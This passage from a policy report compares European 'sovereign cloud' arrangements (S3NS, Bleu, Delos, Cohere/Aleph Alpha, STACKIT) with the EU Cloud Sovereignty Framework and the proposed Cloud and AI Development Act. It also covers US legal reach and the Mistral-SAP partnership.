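1. Google places new software on a secured server that serves as a quarantine zone.
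2. Thales, which has access to the source code, examines it.
3. Thales alone decides whether and when to install it, and Google doesn't learn what happens after the delivery.

This arrangement is stricter than anything Microsoft, Amazon or Google offers in the clouds they own. If the US ordered Google to add a hidden function for copying data, Google would have to get it past engineers at Thales, a defence company, who would be looking for such functions. Thales has also promised to keep the service running for twelve months if updates stop. After that, S3NS would have to maintain millions of lines of Google's code itself or move its customers elsewhere.

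Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, and Microsoft has no stake in it. It offers Microsoft's office software as well as its cloud, which S3NS can't match. In May 2026 it was serving customers but did not yet have the SecNumCloud qualification. Limantour said Bleu can run, support and bill for its services without Microsoft, though he didn't know exactly how it installs updates.

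Delos Cloud is the closest German equivalent and would be the most relevant of the three to Kassel. According to Microsoft, a German company with German staff runs it from data centres in Germany, separately from Microsoft's worldwide cloud. It is meant for federal, state and local agencies. Microsoft restricts its partner clouds to public bodies and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary German manufacturer can't use Delos.

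A US court would gain little by ordering Microsoft or Google to produce a file from one of these clouds, because neither company controls the data. The court could still reach the partners, since SAP, Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States. In that respect they are more like Cohere than like a purely domestic company. The US government could also stop deliveries of new software, and a European owner could not prevent that.

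### The question in the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). Carniaux was asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened (PPC Land, *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*).

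Critics of American clouds have quoted the answer ever since, sometimes inaccurately. ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*, for example, mistakenly places it in a court hearing. In 2026, Latombe told the witnesses that Microsoft had dismissed an employee within days of his Senate testimony, and that the head of Microsoft had called one of the employee's answers "a stupid answer to a stupid question". De Bilbao replied that Carniaux's departure had nothing to do with the hearing.

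Microsoft says the risk of disclosure to US investigators is practically nonexistent. De Bilbao gave three reasons: investigators need a judge's approval and probable cause that the data contain evidence of a serious crime, Microsoft contests their demands, and it can't produce data when only the customer has the key.

Chatelain then asked whether Microsoft would have to hand over readable data once a judge had upheld the order and every appeal had failed. After several attempts, de Bilbao offered a written answer. David said the question had never arisen for AWS. Only Geraud de Lescazes answered directly, saying that Google cooperates with judges, whether they are American, German, Canadian or French.

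Any honest company would have to give the same answer, including Cohere if asked about Canadian orders. Carniaux's testimony damaged Microsoft because its marketing had encouraged customers to think that storing data in Europe protected it from US orders.

The companies' statements that they have disclosed nothing, or almost nothing, are hard to verify because US law restricts what they may publish about secret national-security orders. Google reports these orders only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. David said that AWS's figure of zero disclosures of data belonging to foreign companies and governments covered secret requests. Latombe doubted that any company could publish such an exact number.

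### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court used Microsoft's software, and American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

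Microsoft said at the time that it had never suspended its services to the court itself, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. De Bilbao repeated under oath in 2026 that Microsoft had not cut the services, and offered to send a note with details.

Much of the dispute is about whether Microsoft or the court closed Khan's account, though he lost access either way. Microsoft acknowledges the loss of access in its statement but leaves open who closed the account. The court may have done it to avoid putting everyone else's service at risk.

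About two weeks before the report, Microsoft had promised to contest suspension orders. The promise would not have helped him, because Appendix D does not cover the court and the sanctions targeted one person, not a government's cloud service. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

American sanctions have also affected Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court. Latombe asked Google whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even for private use. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not. A sanctioned official at a German ministry would presumably have the same problem with any service that an American company runs, wherever the servers are.

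### The case for the American providers

In *Sovereignty vs. security*, an interview with Zorz (2026), Microsoft security officer Roger Halbheer argues that customers are wrong to start with the supplier's nationality. He says that governments almost everywhere, including in Europe, can compel providers, and that a system under an attacker's control is not sovereign. He argues that the speed of the defence matters most because attackers can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit in well under 24 hours.

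Halbheer advises customers to decide separately for each task. Those who stay in a large cloud can gain considerable control cheaply, for example by managing their own encryption keys, and still keep the provider's monitoring and automatic defences. Costs rise steeply when they move to their own servers, because their staff must then install every patch and detect every intrusion.

Large cloud providers' scale helps them protect data. AWS says it analyses 400 trillion network flows a day and blocked more than 300 million ransomware attempts in 2025. After Russia's invasion in 2022, it helped Ukraine move more than ten petabytes of government data out of reach of missiles. Keeping that data in a domestic data centre would nominally have been more sovereign, but it would have been more dangerous.

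The argument also rests on litigation. Microsoft sued the US government four times during Barack Obama's presidency, and its dispute over emails stored in Ireland reached the Supreme Court. Cohere has no comparable record of defending customers against government demands, and as a much smaller company it could less easily afford a long case against the US or Canadian government.

European governments also give cloud providers orders. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. The case supports Halbheer's point about governments. It also contradicts de Bilbao's claim that the likelihood of a "kill switch" is extremely low or even non-existent, since Microsoft had used one ten months before that claim.

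Large providers can also have major security failures. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. An official US review concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. A small authority is still probably safer from criminals in Microsoft's cloud than on a server that its two IT employees maintain when they have time. But a sanctions order would completely stop even a well-defended service.

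## The promises compared on the same criteria

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Cohere all sell services they call sovereign, and each defines the word for itself. In October 2025 the European Commission wrote a common set of criteria for its own cloud purchases. Because the criteria are designed for cloud services, they only partly fit an AI company with a government shareholder, but they make the promises easier to compare.

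### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives. Evaluators question each bidder about all eight and check the answers against supporting documents and public information.

| Objective | Weight in the score | Examples of what evaluators examine |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who takes the decisions, protection against a change of control, EU financing and jobs |
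| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Whether only the customer controls the keys, where the AI models are trained |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign supplier |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of chips, firmware and software |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and open-source licences |
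| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, ability to write and install patches independently |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use, recycling, emissions |

For each objective, the evaluators assign a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and control is still exclusively foreign.
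- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but the service depends on foreign suppliers in important ways.
- SEAL-3: foreign companies have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that misses one. Under the implementation guidance for the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a service's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, so excellent encryption can't make up for a foreign owner.

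The buyer then ranks the remaining bids by a score out of 100. For each objective, it divides the points a bidder earned by the maximum and multiplies the result by the objective's weight, then adds up the eight results. Suppose one bidder earns 80% of the points on every objective except legal exposure, where it earns nothing, for a score of 72. A second bidder that earns 70% on every objective scores 70 and loses, although it is much better protected from foreign courts. Only the minimum levels prevent this outcome. The Commission says it gave legal exposure a low weight because its tender has other safeguards, which a city copying the formula may not have.

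### STACKIT's level and Google's technology

The Commission first used the framework in a €180 million tender for the EU's institutions, with SEAL-2 as the minimum. It chose four providers in April 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), STACKIT, the French company Scaleway and a group led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom reached SEAL-3. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, uses Google technology through S3NS and reached SEAL-2.

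STACKIT's level does not carry over to Cohere's models. Under the guidance, evaluators should also assess the bidder's subcontractors and suppliers, and AI should be designed in the EU to reach SEAL-3. Cohere developed its Command models mainly in Canada. If STACKIT included one of them in its service, the whole service could drop to SEAL-2, the same level as Google's technology at S3NS. Kolibri, which Aleph Alpha developed in Germany, might qualify for a higher level. These are inferences from the criteria. No official level appears to be public for Cohere, or for a sovereign cloud that an American company owns.

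Even the official levels deserve some caution. Post Telecom's group includes OVHcloud, which was already fighting a Canadian court order for data stored in Europe when the Commission made the award. The guidance describes SEAL-3 as complete insulation from non-EU law. The Commission rated one offer, not OVHcloud's whole business, but the rating is still hard to reconcile with the Canadian case.

The guidance also says that SEAL-4 is of no practical use today because Europe depends on foreign chips. The Commission suggests that relaxing SEAL-4 would help buyers distinguish providers by their vulnerability to hostile takeovers. The framework is therefore poorly suited to measuring the risk that a German veto over a sale of Cohere would address.

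The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) invites public and private organisations to use the framework themselves. Doing so would take some effort, since the guidance describes 43 questions, and evaluators ask 19 of them separately about every technical layer. Much of the evidence comes from the bidders, and the Commission found it laborious to check.

### How the proposed EU law would treat a Canadian parent

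The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would make some sovereignty requirements compulsory for public buyers. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Its four assurance levels are separate from the SEAL levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington, summarises the main requirements:

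- Level 1 requires infrastructure and customer data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that it does not have to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government.
- Level 2 requires everyone and everything involved in running the service to be in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
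- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, unless the Commission recognises the owner's country.
- Level 4 allows no such exception, and no foreign company may control the development of the software.

Providers could certify themselves for level 1 but would need an independent audit for the other levels. Member states would assess which public activities need more than level 1, and authorities would have up to 12 months to move to a suitable service. Authorities could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a recent tender had failed, or if the cost were disproportionate.

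Most contracts would remain open to Cohere. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by the digital-policy think tank Open Future, puts about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). Level 2 would require Cohere to run the service without its engineers in Toronto, which would give it a commercial reason to keep technical staff in Heidelberg.

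Level 3 is the obstacle, and the one-euro stake would not remove it. The proposal's test is who can exercise decisive influence over a provider. A German veto might block some decisions by Cohere's board, but Aleph Alpha would still belong to a company in Toronto. S3NS would pass the same test because Thales controls it, even though its software comes from Google. A law meant to reduce dependence on American providers could therefore favour Google's technology over Cohere's own cloud service.

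Cohere might get around this by supplying the model to STACKIT and letting Schwarz's staff run it, which would make the provider German. But level 3 includes the level 2 requirements, which call for audits of foreign software's source code, so Cohere would probably have to open its code to an auditor. The service could not reach level 4 as long as Cohere controlled the model's development from Toronto.

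Recognising Canada as an "associated third country" would be simpler, but the proposal's conditions go beyond data access. The country must not be able to make a provider comply with sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise, or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. Canada has both a sanctions law and an export-control law, so a strict reading could exclude it. The Commission would also have to consider that the EU's adequacy decision for Canada covers only businesses subject to the federal privacy law. Open Future wants a public consultation before any recognition decision, and a published assessment of each condition.

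These levels apply to purchases of cloud services. A model that the Kassel welfare office buys and runs on its own server probably falls outside them. Another article of the proposal would cover innovative AI systems as well as cloud services, and would require buyers to give bidders some credit for contributing to European industry. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, too few to decide most tenders. Cohere could earn some of those points for research in Heidelberg.

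### German and Canadian procurement rules

Under current law, a German authority generally can't reject Cohere just for being Canadian. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment. But Canada has two such agreements, the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and its own trade agreement with the EU. Cohere can also bid through Aleph Alpha, which is a German company whoever owns it.

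Security is the main exception. German law lets authorities award contracts outside the normal procedure when essential security interests require it. Since 2014, federal authorities have also been able to ask bidders on sensitive IT contracts to declare that they have no duty to pass confidential information to foreign intelligence services. Cohere might have difficulty signing that declaration if Canada's lawful-access bill takes effect.

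Canada's public purchasing still depends heavily on American companies. Seven of the eight federally approved cloud providers are American, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Does a Sovereign Cloud Really Mean*. The government is trying to change this with contracts for Canadian AI companies, as heise reported in April, and with a "Buy Canadian" policy that favours domestic suppliers in large federal purchases. These measures help Cohere at home but could hurt it in Europe, because the proposed EU law would recognise Canada only if European cloud companies had equivalent access to Canadian public contracts.

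### Three arrangements side by side

The table compares what customers would get from Cohere with the two main ways of buying American cloud technology in Europe. "Unknown" means no published document settles the point.

| | Cohere on STACKIT or a customer's servers | Sovereign cloud owned by a US provider | US technology run by a European company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Canadian parent; the German Schwarz Group owns STACKIT | American parent | European operator; Google holds 5% of S3NS |
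| Veto over a sale | Unknown; Germany has not published its special rights | No European special right known | France has a special share in Thales; none known at Delos |
| Place of data | Customer's building, or STACKIT's data centres in Germany and Austria | EU | France or Germany |
| Control of keys | Customer on its own servers; unknown on STACKIT | Provider by default, customer if it chooses | Probably the operator or the customer |
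| Exposure to foreign orders | Canadian and some American orders, for data Cohere can reach | American orders to the parent | American orders to the technology supplier yield little data; the operator's own US business adds some risk |
| Survival if cut off | A customer's own copy keeps running without updates; unknown on STACKIT | Amazon says its cloud would keep running, but an order to its parent could still close it | Keeps running without new software; Thales promises twelve months |
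| Chip supply | Mostly American designs | Mostly American designs | Mostly American designs |
| Enforceability | State's rights unknown; customers can enforce their contracts | Some promises are in contracts, others only in announcements | Customers can enforce contracts with the operator; its terms with the US supplier are unknown |

The chip row is the only one where all three arrangements have the same weakness. The Commission's framework gives the most weight to the supply chain, but the proposed law excludes hardware from the sovereignty assessment. Open Future objects that software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. The exclusion is understandable, since a strict chip test would leave public authorities with almost nothing to buy. But it means a service could reach the highest legal level and still depend on American permission to get new servers.

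### A future sale or an order tomorrow

Germany's special rights concern Cohere's future, while the American companies' promises are mostly about keeping a service running and contesting government orders. Berlin evidently finds Cohere's present owners acceptable but has reason to worry that an American might buy the company. That concern doesn't apply to Microsoft, which is already American.

The difference holds up fairly well, with two exceptions. Amazon uses company law to make a promise about operations, saying that its German companies' articles of association provide for their staff to maintain the service alone. The other exception is S3NS, where Thales runs Google's technology. The French state has a golden share in Thales that lets it stop an investor from passing certain ownership thresholds and oppose the sale of some strategic assets. S3NS's customers therefore have a state safeguard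 over the operator's ownership as well as a promise about updates. France has no such rights over Google, which develops the software.

Customers would need different promises to protect them from a sudden export ban and from a takeover. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users on 12 June 2026, customers needed a copy they could run themselves or a second supplier. A German veto over Anthropic's sale would not have helped. Appendix D, Microsoft's contractual promise to sue over such orders, would have given a government customer legal support, but perhaps no service in the meantime. If an American company tried to buy Cohere in 2029, a veto would be the better protection, provided that it existed and covered the right company, because a promise to contest orders would not stop the purchase.

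A veto would count for very little under the Commission's framework. Protection against a change of control is one of six factors under the strategic objective. If all six counted equally, it would be worth 2.5 points out of 100, and investment and jobs another 2.5. These factors may matter more than their share of the points, because the Commission can reject a provider that falls below the minimum level. But neither would improve a provider's score on the other seven objectives, and a welfare office choosing a service for next year would be right to care more about who can switch that service off.

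### The same model on the same server

Most of these differences shrink on an air-gapped server. Suppose the Kassel office installs a Cohere model on a machine with two Nvidia chips and disconnects the machine from outside networks. The office could buy the model and support from Cohere, or it could get the same weights from an American company under that company's own licence.

Because the system is air-gapped, neither supplier can read the benefit application, give it to a court or switch the model off remotely. Choosing the Canadian supplier therefore gives the office almost no extra protection for the files it processes that day.

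The supplier's nationality matters again when the office needs something new, such as a security fix, a licence renewal or a better model. An American export ban could stop the US supplier from providing these while Cohere continued to deliver from Toronto, and a Canadian ban could do the reverse. An office that has a permanent licence and can maintain the surrounding software itself could tolerate a ban for years, but one that relies on monthly support could not.

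A supplier's nationality may also affect trust in the model itself. An air gap stops a hidden function from sending data out, but the model could still give subtly biased advice, and nobody can reliably detect such behaviour by inspecting the weights. Some authorities will therefore prefer a supplier from a friendly country even for an air-gapped server. In this example the weights are identical, so changing the supplier would not change that risk.

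### Ministers on a steering board

France and Germany chose another form of public oversight when they announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral and the German software company SAP. The partners want to build AI into the software that public administrations use for finance and other internal tasks, according to *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (BMDS, 2025), a press release from Germany's digital ministry. They also plan agents that help civil servants draft documents and help citizens check whether they qualify for a benefit, which would be close to the Kassel office's work.

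The responsible ministers of both countries are to chair a board that steers the cooperation and coordinates the two companies' contributions. The partners planned to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing by mid-2026 and to introduce selected applications between 2026 and 2030.

Unlike a special share, which gives power over a company, such a board has power over a project. Ministers could demand an audit trail, drop an application that works badly or bring in another supplier, all without owning a share. A one-euro shareholder in Cohere would normally have no say in any of this. But the board could not stop someone from buying Mistral. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML reportedly holds 11% of Mistral (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*), which is far too little to block a sale by itself. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, promised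 that the value generated by AI would remain under European control, but the release describes no shareholder right that would secure this.

The board also depends on the governments staying interested. Ministers change, and a board that meets twice a year can start approving whatever the companies propose. The board's main advantage is that it can respond to problems nobody foresaw, while consent rights cover only the decisions their drafters anticipated. Germany could combine the approaches by setting up a similar board for its own projects with Cohere and reserving the special share for decisions about a sale.

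The partnership does not fully separate Germany from American technology either, since SAP also owns Delos Cloud, which runs Microsoft's software. The release describes the partnership as open to other European providers, but it is unclear whether Aleph Alpha would still count as one under a Canadian parent.

### The charge of sovereignty washing

Critics accuse companies, usually American ones, of "sovereignty washing" when they market a service as sovereign but leave customers dependent on a foreign owner or government. The Commission makes essentially the same complaint in its proposed law, arguing that providers' special versions for Europe do not solve the problems of foreign legal reach and possible disruption. Tech Policy Press likewise argues that the large American providers' current offers look nothing like cloud sovereignty.

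Open Future also criticises the Commission, concluding that the proposed law would probably preserve the status quo, because level 2 leaves room for American companies' sovereign clouds and most authorities could end up requiring no more than level 1. The law firm Pinsent Masons doesn't criticise the proposal, but it also thinks that what the large providers already offer probably meets levels 1 and 2. Both may be too confident about level 2. An American parent cannot exempt itself from US sanctions, so an auditor would have to decide whether a German subsidiary's safeguards were enough.

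Defenders of the American clouds reply that strict requirements make sense only for a few sensitive systems. ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, makes this case for Canada in *From Sovereignty to Control*. The paper accepts that a domestic server does not prevent foreign access, and recommends customer-held encryption keys, contracts that make switching easy, and backup systems. This is good advice for ordinary office work, but it is less convincing for a benefits system that has to pay people on the first of the month, because encryption keys protect the files without keeping the service running.

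The Commission's tender supports a more moderate defence. S3NS met the minimum level with Google's technology. According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), this suggests that foreign technology can count as sovereign under strict enough governance. But S3NS ranked one level below the providers that develop their own technology, and under the guidance, a SEAL-2 service may still lose its security updates if the foreign supplier cuts it off.

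The charge also fits parts of Cohere's marketing. The company advertises independence from American providers, but its hosted service runs on Google's cloud and its governance safeguards are secret. An authority that chose the hosted service because of Germany's special rights would be mistaken. The charge is much weaker for self-hosted models, because customers can check that the system works without a connection.

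Whether a Canadian supplier counts as sovereign for Germany depends on the definition of sovereignty. Stefane Fermigier of EuroStack, an industry initiative that wants public buyers to favour European technology, found the Commission's criteria strikingly close to his group's "Buy European" proposal. The definition in his paper, *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal* (2025), would leave little room for a company run from Toronto. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital-industry association Bitkom, gave Kaufmann a looser one, under which a country needs substantial capabilities of its own in key technologies and must be free to choose where it buys the rest. Cohere can fit that definition, but only if German authorities can switch away from it, which means keeping their data and applications in a form that Mistral or another supplier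 could take over.
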